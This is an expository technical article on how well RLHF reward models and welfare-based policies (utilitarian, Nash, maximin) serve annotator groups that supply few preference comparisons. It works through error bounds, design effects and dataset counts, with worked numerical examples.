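# Error bounds for minority groups with scarce preference data

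## What does a welfare guarantee learned from comparisons promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure for adapting AI language models to human preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a comparison. Developers fit a statistical model to many thousands of comparisons. This model gives every response a number, called its reward, and the developers then train the language model to favour responses with high rewards.

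Annotators often disagree, and some groups of annotators supply far fewer comparisons than others. Error bounds for minority groups are theorems about how far a system trained on such data can fall short of the best system for all groups together, and how that shortfall depends on the amount and variety of data from the smallest group.

The question is practical because real preference datasets are lopsided. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, was an attempt to correct this. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its recruitment, which combined census-matched samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States with 33 country-specific studies for the rest of the world. Those 33 studies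 had about 900 participants in total, or fewer than 30 each on average. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is much larger, with over 233,000 choices (each among four responses) from 3,603 annotators, but it covers only five countries.

### From choices to rewards

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

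P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The chance that a person chooses one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance. A lead of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers estimate the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Because only differences enter the formula, comparisons don't determine the overall level of a group's rewards.

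The Bradley–Terry model makes assumptions about how people choose, and people sometimes violate them. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce them. Guarantees built on the model hold to the extent that it describes people's actual preferences.

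Annotators see a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so extending a reward to the rest also requires some structure, which the theory mostly takes to be linear. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes each prompt and response by a list φ of d known features, which in practice come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = θ·φ, so learning it means estimating the d weights in θ. A comparison carries information only about features on which the two responses differ. If a group has compared long responses with short ones but never formal with casual ones, its weight on formality remains a guess. Coverage is how well a group's comparisons span the features that matter.

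Most of the theory for several groups starts from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which calls a group a "party". In its setting, every comparison is labeled with the group whose preference it records, and each group has its own reward weights on the same features. The output is a single policy, a rule for picking a response to each prompt, used for all groups. The group value of a policy is the average reward the group gets from it over the prompts users send.

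### One score for several groups

A policy produces a list of group values, and choosing between two policies requires a formula, called a welfare function, that turns each list into one score. Utilitarian welfare is the mean of the group values, Nash welfare is their geometric mean, and maximin welfare (some papers say "egalitarian") is their minimum. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the choice of function matters. One option has values (3, 0) for two people and another has (1, 1). The first option has the higher mean, 1.5 to 1, but the second has the higher minimum, 1 to 0. The second also has the higher geometric mean, because a single zero makes the product zero.

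All three belong to one family, the power means. For M groups with positive values v₁ to v_M, the score with power α is

W = ((v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M)^(1/α)

When the power α is 1, the formula gives the mean. It approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the score never falls as α rises, so for any one policy, maximin welfare is at most Nash welfare, which is at most utilitarian welfare. According to *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024), maximising the score for any α below 1 rewards a shift of value from a better-off group to a worse-off one. Lowering α gives more weight to low values.

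These formulas weight the groups equally, however many comparisons each has. Zhong and colleagues call this a normative choice and don't consider other weights, while the general family in Pardeshi and colleagues allows each member its own weight. Both approaches set a group's weight in the welfare function separately from its share of the data, but a developer who fits one reward to everyone's comparisons ties the two together.

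### What one pooled reward loses

Zhong and colleagues show the loss with two equal groups and three responses, A, B and C. The first group gives the responses rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Response B is the compromise because it gives both groups 1/2, whereas A and C each give one group 1 and the other 0.

Without group labels, the two groups' opposing preferences cancel out. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group picks A over B 62% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. For A over C, the rates are 73% and 27%, which also average to 50%, and the pooled rate for B over C is 50% too. A single reward fitted to this record gives all three responses the same score, and more comparisons would not change that. The winner then depends on sampling noise or an arbitrary rule for ties, and if it is A or C, one group gets nothing.

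With the labels, the developer can fit two rewards and see the conflict. B scores 1/2 under both maximin and Nash welfare, while the alternatives score 0. Under utilitarian welfare all three score 1/2, so the developer needs both the labels and a welfare function that rewards balance to favor B, the compromise.

The exact tie depends on the two groups supplying equal shares of the comparisons. If the first group instead supplies 60%, and every pair of responses comes up equally often, then A beats B about 52% of the time and C about 55% of the time in the pooled data, and the pooled reward ranks A first. A's lead grows as the first group's share rises. In this example, pooling never ranks B alone at the top, however the data are split between the groups.

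The example reflects a general theorem proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). With unlimited data and no restriction on its form, a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other candidates. Pooling is therefore a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it as one. It is not always a bad rule for compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. The A/B/C example is a case where that tendency fails, and it does not imply that pooling always picks an extreme.

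Pooling feedback poses a greater risk to smaller groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) writes the pooled choice probabilities as an average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share η of the feedback. It then derives a minimum distance between the pooled reward weights and those of a group with sufficiently distinctive preferences. This minimum is proportional to 1 − η, which is 0.1 for a group with 90% of the feedback and 0.99 for a group with 1%. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it.

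A developer also cannot drop the labels and infer the groups later from the same choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. The A/B/C example makes this plausible. Two opposed camps produce the same 50% splits as a population that is indifferent among the three responses. If people ranked all three without error, both camps would always put B in the middle, but the indifferent population would not.

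### Reading the guarantee

Group labels remove the distortion from pooling but add statistical noise. If each group's reward must be estimated from that group's own comparisons, a group with few comparisons gets a poor estimate. The guarantee limits the welfare lost to such errors.

A welfare guarantee limits the learned policy's suboptimality, which is the true welfare of the best policy minus the true welfare of the learned one. Nobody can compute suboptimality directly, because it depends on the true rewards, but a theorem can show that it is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, suppose δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. If the developer repeated the whole data collection many times, with new prompts, response pairs and choices, the learned policy would come within 0.1 of the best attainable welfare in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% refers to repeated samples of data, not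 to the share of users or groups whom the policy serves well.

The protection this gives a single group depends on the welfare function. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the best attainable score is 0.5, and ε is again 0.1. A maximin guarantee then puts every group at 0.4 or higher. A Nash guarantee keeps the geometric mean at 0.4 or higher, but three groups could still have values of 1, 1 and 0.064. A utilitarian guarantee keeps only the arithmetic mean at 0.4 or higher, so a single group could have any value, even 0 if the other two have 0.6 each.

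The guarantee also depends on the procedure used to choose a policy. Zhu and colleagues studied a single group and compared two ways of using the same data. The first takes the best-fitting reward and always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. They constructed cases in which this policy has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons it learns from. The second, pessimism, scores a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, and under the same coverage condition its loss shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Without pessimism, a policy can choose a response that annotators have rarely compared just because its reward was overestimated by chance.

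Zhong and colleagues extend the pessimistic procedure to several groups and prove a bound for each of the three welfare functions. Their theorems assume correct and persistent group labels, honest answers, linear rewards and adequate coverage. The bounds compare the learned policy only with the best deterministic policy, meaning one that always answers the same prompt in the same way. If response B is removed from the example above, every deterministic policy leaves one group with 0, so choosing either A or C has a maximin suboptimality of zero, even though a coin toss between them would give both groups an expected value of 1/2.

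The main theorems also assume that every group supplies the same number of comparisons, n. Zhong and colleagues add, in describing their simulations, that the results remain valid for unequal groups if n is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. If a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and the smallest group supplied 100 of them, the bound uses n = 100.

### A running example

Suppose three groups, A, B and C, supply those 10,000 comparisons, and a developer wants to judge one candidate policy.

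| Group | Comparisons | Group value under the candidate policy | Standard error of the estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
| B | 900 | 0.6 | 0.033 |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | 0.100 |

The policy's utilitarian welfare is 0.533, its Nash welfare 0.458 and its maximin welfare 0.2. If the developer weighted the groups by their number of comparisons instead of equally, the mean would be 0.776, of which group C would contribute 0.002.

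Group C is a statistical minority, meaning it has few comparisons. It is also the worst-off group, with the lowest value under this policy. Under a different policy with values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, group C would still be the statistical minority, but the worst-off group would be A, about which the developer has plenty of data. A statistical minority can also be a large population, because a country of many millions may supply only a few dozen annotators.

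Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of the feedback ranks information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, below other content, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but the low-income students, who supplied few of the comparisons, lose advice they need to see how they could afford college.

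The standard errors in the table are calculated as 1/√n, where n is the group's number of comparisons. This is a simplification, since real errors also depend on the number of features and on coverage. With these standard errors, an estimate of group A's value will usually fall between 0.79 and 0.81, and an estimate of group C's value between 0.1 and 0.3. About one time in twenty, the estimate for group C will fall outside the range from 0 to 0.4. A developer who applied the same formula to all 10,000 comparisons would report a standard error of 0.01, a tenth of the standard error for group C.

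## How fast does the error in one group's reward fall as it supplies more comparisons?

The error in a group's estimated reward falls with the square root of the number of its comparisons, so the group must supply four times as many to halve it. Zhu and colleagues proved this for a single reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, and Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, restate the result for one group among several. Let θ be the group's true feature weights and θ̂ the weights that make its recorded choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

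‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

Here n is the number of comparisons from the group, d is the number of features, and B is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector. C is a constant that does not depend on the group, and the theorem does not specify its value. The symbols γ and λ come from the proof.

The left side of the bound measures the error in a norm that depends on the group's comparisons. For each comparison, let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. The group's covariance matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over its comparisons, and the norm uses the matrix Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, the squared norm equals the average of ((θ̂ − θ)·x)², which is the mean squared error in the estimated reward gap between two responses, over the pairs the group has judged. The bound therefore limits errors on pairs like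 those in the data, and only indirectly on others.

### Where the terms come from

The proof compares how sharply the data distinguish good weights from bad ones with how random the recorded choices are.

Fitting the reward means minimising a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the recorded choices. Weights far from the truth fit visibly worse if the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, but many different weights fit about equally well if it is nearly flat. Each comparison adds curvature of p(1 − p) in the direction x, where p is the probability that one response beats the other. This curvature is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1, and 0.02 when they differ by 4. A developer therefore learns little about the size of the gap from a choice that almost everyone makes the same way. γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) possible under the limits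 on weights and features.

Zhu and colleagues give γ as 1/(2 + e^−LB + e^LB), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector, but LB should be 2LB in both exponents. Two vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so a reward gap can reach 2LB, and the proof in their appendix uses 2LB. Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the error. If LB is 1, correcting it lowers γ from 0.197 to 0.105 and almost doubles the bound. If LB is 3, the bound becomes 18 times larger. The correction doesn't change how the bound depends on n.

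Even when the model has exactly the right weights, people's choices vary randomly around their probabilities. If the choices are independent, these deviations tend to cancel out, and the squared size of what remains is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. The d appears because every feature contributes noise, and the log(1/δ) appears because the guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average. With 10 features, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the error bound by only about 6%. Dividing the noise by the curvature gives the first term under the square root.

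The second term, λB², comes from adding λI to Σ, which keeps the norm above zero in directions that no comparison tests and doesn't affect how the developer fits the reward. Both θ̂ and θ have length at most B, so they lie at most 2B apart, and adding λI contributes at most a multiple of λB². If the comparisons test every direction, λ can be zero, which removes the term. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues recommend shrinking λ as n grows, so that the second term equals the first.

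Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no method can beat the square-root rate in the worst case. For a fixed level of coverage and enough data, there is always some problem on which a given method loses at least a constant times √(d/n) of reward. Doing better requires information from outside the group's own comparisons, such as comparisons from other groups.

But the proof requires the features to stay fixed. When the developer trains the whole network and the reward is no longer linear in the network's weights, the bound gains a term that does not shrink with n. Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove this term.

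### The error for groups A, B and C

In the running example, suppose there are 10 features, all well tested, and no true or estimated reward gap exceeds 1. Then γ is 0.197 and λ can be zero. The table uses C = 1 and δ = 0.05. Its last column gives √(4d/n), the usual large-sample approximation of the typical error for this kind of model when most pairs are close to a tie.

| Group | Comparisons | Bound on the error in a reward gap | Typical error |
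|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| B | 900 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| C | 100 | 1.83 | 0.63 |

Two gaps that both lie between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so a bound of 1.83 rules out almost nothing for group C. Group C's typical error of 0.63 is smaller but still large enough to make a tie look like a 65% preference, while group A's error of 0.07 makes a tie look like a 52% preference.

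The ratios are more reliable than the absolute values, because C and γ cancel out. Group C's error is about 9.5 (√90) times group A's. Group C has 100 comparisons and would need 9,000 of equal variety to match group A. Adding 300 to its current 100 would halve its error.

Mukherjee and colleagues saw this kind of shortage in an experiment with film reviews, where a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. They fitted a separate reward to each group and trained the model to raise the lower of the two group values, as in MaxMin-RLHF. The minority came close to parity only when it supplied about 20% of the data. That figure is probably specific to the experiment, since the bound depends on the number of comparisons, not the group's share. A group that supplies 1% of 100,000 comparisons has 1,000, five times as many as a group that supplies 20% of 1,000.

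### What the norm hides

Suppose again that a group has compared long responses with short ones but never formal with casual ones, this time with 9,000 comparisons and no other features. Every x then points along the length axis. When λ is zero, an error in the formality weight adds nothing to the norm, so the bound is satisfied however wrong that weight is. A positive λ doesn't help, because it only adds the assumption that the weights have length at most B.

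If 90 of the 9,000 comparisons instead vary formality by one unit each, the entries of Σ become 0.99 for length and 0.01 for formality. If the bound on the norm is ε, the formality weight can be off by up to ε/√0.01, or 10ε. Using only the 90 comparisons about formality would give the same limit. Group C could reach that limit by using 90 of its 100 comparisons to vary formality.

A small group is more likely to have such gaps because, as Mukherjee and colleagues note, its data control the error in only a few directions. A hundred comparisons can test at most 100 independent directions, while a language model's feature vectors typically have thousands of entries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful responses usually occupy a much smaller space. If so, the problem is less severe than d implies, by an amount that depends on the group and its prompts.

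A policy doesn't need every weight, though. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem for the pessimistic policy, the loss of reward is at most the error bound multiplied by a coverage coefficient,

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and v is any fixed reference vector. (The reference is harmless because only differences in reward matter; Zhu and colleagues advise using the most common feature vector in the data.) If the best policy differs from the reference by one unit of length, the coefficient in the example with 90 formality comparisons is about 1. If it differs by one unit of formality, the coefficient is 10. Without any comparisons on formality, it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

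The same gap explains why more data may not help a policy without pessimism. In Zhu and colleagues' example, four responses have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. The fourth response has the highest reward, 0.1. All but one of the comparisons set the first response against the second, which tests only the second feature. The remaining comparison tests the first feature by setting the second response against the third, and the second, which is worse, has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy typically chooses a response with a reward of about −1. Repeating the common comparison cannot correct this error. The pessimistic policy avoids it because the fourth response differs from the third only on the well-tested feature.

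Real datasets have gaps in coverage too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* took the prompts from PRISM and varied only the candidate responses. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed particular values, such as traditional ones, and the researchers trained models on its choices. They measured success by how often the same judge found that the trained model expressed those values better than the original model.

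For traditional values, one small Llama model trained directly on the chosen and rejected responses won 49% of the time when all candidates were independent samples from a single model. It won 56% with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and 81% when one model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each prompt. The number of prompts was the same each time and the judge's preference was consistent, so neither scarcity nor disagreement explains the difference. In a separate test on everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained at least one traditional response, compared with 60% of the varied sets. An AI judge is more consistent than any human annotator, but a human group with traditional values would have had the same lack of options.

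### Many comparisons from few people

The noise term in the bound assumes that choices are independent, but two choices by the same person usually aren't, because that person's tastes affect both. If the aim is to learn what a group prefers, rather than what its five annotators prefer, the number of comparisons overstates the evidence.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to correct for correlation between responses from the same person. If each annotator makes m comparisons and any two of them have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the raw count by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. The formula is exact for simple averages, such as how often a group picks the longer response, and is a reasonable guide for reward weights.

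Suppose group C's 100 comparisons come from 5 annotators who made 20 each, and the correlation between answers from the same annotator is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 100 comparisons are as informative as about 21 independent ones, and the error is 2.2 times what it would be with 100 independent comparisons. The value 0.2 is illustrative but not extreme. If the group as a whole picks the longer response half the time, a correlation of 0.2 means that individual annotators' rates typically lie about 22 percentage points above or below 50%.

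Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators barely helps. As m grows, the effective size approaches the number of annotators divided by ρ, so five annotators can never provide the equivalent of more than 25 independent comparisons. Adding new annotators helps much more. If 20 annotators make 100 comparisons in total, these are equivalent to 56 independent ones, while 100 comparisons from 100 annotators are equivalent to the full 100. If group A's annotators also made 20 comparisons each, group A has 450 annotators, and group C needs 445 more to match it.

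Uneven contributions reduce the effective size further. Suppose one of the five annotators made 80 of the 100 comparisons and the others made 5 each. The usual correction takes, for each comparison, the total number its annotator made, and replaces m with the average of these totals, which is 65 here. The effective size drops to about 7.

### Counts in public datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports how many participants belong to each demographic group, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a median of 19 comparisons per PRISM participant. The table multiplies each group's size by this median to get a rough count of its comparisons, then applies the design effect with the same assumed correlation of 0.2.

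| PRISM group | Participants | Approximate comparisons | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 969 | 18,400 | 4,000 |
| Born in Asia | 60 | 1,140 | 250 |
| Jewish | 42 | 800 | 170 |
| Muslim | 31 | 590 | 130 |
| Non-binary | 21 | 400 | 87 |
| Middle Eastern or Arab | 14 | 270 | 58 |
| Born in India | 9 | 170 | 37 |
| Indigenous | 8 | 150 | 33 |

These figures are probably a little high, because 104 of the 1,500 participants completed only the opening survey. If they were exact, the error for Indigenous participants would be 11 times that for white participants, even with equal coverage.

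Each comparison in this count is one turn of a conversation. Participants rated up to four responses in the first turn and two in each later turn. A developer could split a four-way rating into six pairs and report a much larger dataset, but Zhu and colleagues' error bound for data split this way still divides by the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. Later turns probably add less than the first because both responses come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that such responses were more alike in style and content and received closer scores.

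Community Alignment has far more data per person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons. At a correlation of 0.2, the median annotator's comparisons carry as much information about the group as 4.7 independent ones, against 4.1 in PRISM. More than tripling the comparisons per person therefore adds only about 14% to the evidence on the group, although the extra comparisons are valuable for learning what each individual wants. The dataset's advantage for studying groups is that it includes more people. The subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 annotators, an average of 443 per country, which is equivalent to roughly 2,100 independent comparisons per country. Smaller groups within a country will have far fewer. Contributions are also uneven, with the median annotator completing 26 conversations and the most active completing 249.

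This count is impossible for some datasets. HH, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but does not break them down by annotator.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how the number of participants affects the choice of a language model. From the census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants, picked the model those participants rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population rated it. They picked a worse model more often when they drew fewer participants. In a separate ranking exercise, the top ten models were hard to tell apart even with samples of 100 people. Choosing one of 21 models is much easier than estimating a reward for every possible response, and PRISM's Indigenous and India-born groups each have fewer than 10 people.

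## Why do maximin and Nash objectives suffer more than an average?

A badly estimated reward does little damage if the welfare function hardly depends on that group. The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum differ a great deal in how much they depend on any one group, yet Zhong and colleagues prove the same upper bound on suboptimality for all three. In simplified form, it is

suboptimality ≤ K · (largest c_m) · Γ

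where K is a constant and c_m is the coverage coefficient of group m for the best policy's responses. Γ limits the error in every group's estimated reward, and it falls as 1/√n, where n is again the number of comparisons from the smallest group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social aim and not the difficulty of learning the rewards. This describes the bound accurately, but the actual losses can differ.

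### One ceiling for three scores

The bounds coincide because the proof uses the error of the worst-estimated group as the bound for every group. If every group value is off by at most e, then the mean and the minimum are also off by at most e. A similar limit holds for the geometric mean as long as every group value stays well above zero.

Keeping the groups' errors separate gives a tighter result for the mean. In the running example, the standard errors of the three group values are 0.011, 0.033 and 0.100. If all three estimates miss by one standard error in the same direction, the mean misses by 0.048, about half of group C's error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard error of the mean is only 0.035. If only one of ten groups were short of data, the error in the mean would be roughly a tenth of that group's error. For utilitarian welfare, the shared bound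 can therefore be too high by a factor of up to M, the number of groups.

### How much each score depends on one group

The sensitivity of welfare to a group is the change in the score per unit change in that group's value. For the power means, differentiating the formula gives

∂W/∂v_m = (1/M) · (W/v_m)^(1−α)

At α = 1, the sensitivity is 1/M for every group. As α approaches 0, it becomes W/(M·v_m), so under Nash welfare a group with a lower value counts for more. As α goes to minus infinity, it approaches 1 for the worst-off group and 0 for all others, unless two groups tie for last place.

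The standard error of estimated welfare is calculated by multiplying each group's standard error by its sensitivity, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared products. This assumes that the groups' errors are independent and small. The table applies the calculation to the candidate policy with group values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Welfare function | Sensitivity to A | Sensitivity to B | Sensitivity to C | Standard error of welfare |
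|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by number of comparisons | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| Nash | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.077 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |

The weighted mean looks precise because it gives group C very little weight. Group C accounts for 89% of the variance in the equal-weight mean and 99% in Nash welfare. To estimate maximin welfare as precisely as the equal-weight mean, the developer would need about 800 comparisons from group C instead of 100.

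However, Nash welfare can be more fragile than maximin, because its sensitivity to a group exceeds 1 when that group's value is below W/M. In this example, that happens for group C when its value drops below 0.13, and at 0.05 the sensitivity is 1.9. Some functions between Nash and maximin are more fragile than maximin even at the original values. For example, the harmonic mean (α = −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 to group C.

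Nash welfare becomes almost impossible to estimate when a group's value is close to zero. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate weighted Nash welfare to a given error and confidence in every case. Suppose nine of ten groups have a value of 1. Nash welfare is 0 if the tenth group never gets a good outcome, but 0.40 if it gets one once in 10,000 times. Even at that rate, an analyst would have a 37% chance of seeing no good outcome in 10,000 observations of the tenth group.

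Zhong and colleagues add a constant C₀ to every reward, large enough to keep all group values positive. But their Nash bound also contains a separate, unstated constant, which has to depend on how far above zero the values stay. With two groups, one of which has a value of 1, raising the other from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.07 to Nash welfare, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.32. The same error in a reward can therefore change Nash welfare almost five times as much when a group's value is near zero.

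### Policies that look good by luck

Choosing a policy involves comparing many noisy estimates, and the highest one tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose a developer has ten candidate policies that all give groups A and B a value of 0.8. One policy gives group C 0.4, and the other nine give it 0.3. If 100 comparisons from group C produce estimates with independent errors and a standard error of 0.1, the policy with the highest estimated minimum is the best one only 34% of the time. With 900 comparisons, this rises to 90%.

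The winner's estimate also tends to be too high. If all ten policies gave group C 0.3, the highest of the ten estimates would average 0.45, overstating welfare by 0.15. Picking the highest of ten equal-weight means would overstate it by about 0.05.

The example assumes independent errors, which makes it worse than most real cases. A developer usually evaluates all candidates with the same fitted weights, so similar policies have similar errors. An error that raises group C's value by the same amount under every policy doesn't change the choice. The danger comes from features that differ between candidates and that few of group C's comparisons cover.

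Pessimism improves the choice of policy only when some policies are better tested than others. If group C's estimate is equally uncertain under all ten policies, pessimism subtracts the same amount from each, and the same policy wins. The developer still gets an estimate of what group C will get that accounts for uncertainty.

*Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) describes the same mechanism in fair machine learning more generally. Marginalised groups often have less data, so an optimiser is more likely to overfit to them, and a model that seems fair in training can be systematically biased against them. Cousins bounds the error in welfare and regret estimated from a finite sample of each group, and recommends collecting enough data from every group. The same risk applies to pairwise comparisons, but the required sample sizes don't, because Cousins's samples measure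 people's gains or losses directly, while comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The estimated minimum also has a bias in the opposite direction. If a policy gives all three groups exactly 0.5, any of the three estimates could be the lowest, and the estimated minimum averages about 0.45 with the standard errors above. If another policy gives groups A and B 0.7 and group C 0.47, its estimated minimum averages 0.47, because A and B are rarely mistaken for the worst off. On average, the second policy therefore looks better under maximin, although its true minimum is lower. The mean has no such bias against policies that treat groups equally.

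### Levels and scales that comparisons cannot reveal

Maximin and Nash objectives can also depend on each group's absolute reward level, which more preference data cannot reveal. Adding 5 to every reward of one group leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the utilitarian ranking of policies unchanged, because every policy's mean rises by the same amount. But it can turn the worst-off group into the best-off one, which matters under maximin, and it can change the Nash ranking too.

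Even adding the same constant to every group's reward can change which policy has the higher Nash welfare. Suppose policy X gives two groups 0.1 and 0.9, and policy Y gives them 0.4 and 0.5. Nash welfare is higher for Y, at 0.45 compared with 0.30 for X. If the developer adds 2 to every reward, it is higher for X, at 2.47 compared with 2.45 for Y. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different best policies, and their guarantees hold only for the value the developer has fixed.

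A large C₀ makes Nash welfare less sensitive to errors, since every ratio W/v_m moves towards 1. But it also makes the Nash ranking resemble the utilitarian one, so the developer gains precision by giving up protection for the group with the lowest value.

Using the same C₀ for all groups doesn't put their rewards on a common level either. If the developer shifts every feature vector by a fixed vector v, no comparison changes, but group m's rewards all change by θ_m·v, which differs from group to group. The groups' reward levels relative to each other therefore depend on the choice of zero for the features.

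The scale of each group's rewards raises a similar problem. The Bradley–Terry model infers rewards from how consistently people choose, so careless answers shrink a group's fitted rewards. Suppose a group's members would choose the better of two responses 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If they answer one question in five at random, they choose it 68% of the time, and the fitted gap falls to 0.78. Disagreement within a group has much the same effect, because opposing choices look like weak preferences. If the zero point is fixed, rescaling one group's values can change utilitarian and maximin rankings but not Nash rankings.

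Social choice theory has classified welfare functions by which comparisons between people they need. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates the results for rules that satisfy standard axioms, such as treating all members alike. If only gains and losses are comparable between people, the rule must use the sum. If levels are comparable, it can use the minimum, and if the values also have a meaningful zero, it can use the geometric mean. If nothing is comparable, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule satisfies the axioms.

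Pairwise comparisons fit the first of these cases at best. A developer can justify a mean by assuming that one unit of fitted reward matters equally in every group. Maximin and Nash welfare also require an assumption about reward levels, which the comparisons cannot test.

One way around this is to measure gains over a reference policy, such as the language model before the new training. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt does not change these gains. Maximin would then protect the group with the smallest gain rather than the group with the lowest value. A group that the reference policy already serves well would get the same priority as one it serves badly if their gains were equal.

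### Finding the worst-off group

Suppose the levels are settled, and the developer estimates group B's value at 0.6 ± 0.067 and group C's at 0.7 ± 0.2, where each margin is two standard errors. The lowest plausible values are 0.533 for B and 0.5 for C, so a pessimistic maximin rule treats C as the worst-off group, even though the odds are almost five to one that B's true value is lower.

This can change which policy the rule selects. A second policy with estimated values of 0.58 for B and 0.72 for C would raise the pessimistic score from 0.500 to 0.513, so the rule would prefer it even though the estimated minimum would fall from 0.60 to 0.58. The pessimistic score is still a valid lower bound for both groups, but the rule prioritizes group C because it has little data, not because it is badly served.

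Mukherjee and colleagues try to calculate how many comparisons a developer needs to identify the worst-off group. Their Theorem 4.2 gives a sufficient number proportional to 1/Δ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is a gap in entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and not a gap between group values. Halving Δ multiplies the sufficient number by at least 16.

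This distribution is the group's Gibbs distribution, the response policy that would be best for that group alone under a penalty for departing from a reference model. It gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of y, r(y) is the group's reward for y, and β sets the penalty's strength. According to Lemma 4.1, which the theorem uses, the worst-off group under the maximin policy is the one whose Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy.

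Adding a constant to one group's rewards shows that the lemma is false. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and β is 1. Group 1 gives them rewards of 0 and 2, and group 2 gives them 0 and 1. The Gibbs distributions then put 88% and 73% on the second response, with entropies of 0.37 and 0.58. Group 2 has the higher entropy and is also worse off, which is consistent with the lemma.

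If we add 5 to both of group 2's rewards, every policy gives group 2 at least 5, while group 1 can get at most 2. Yet the lemma still implies that group 2 is worse off, because its Gibbs distribution and entropy don't change. The linear model allows this whenever one feature has the same value for every response.

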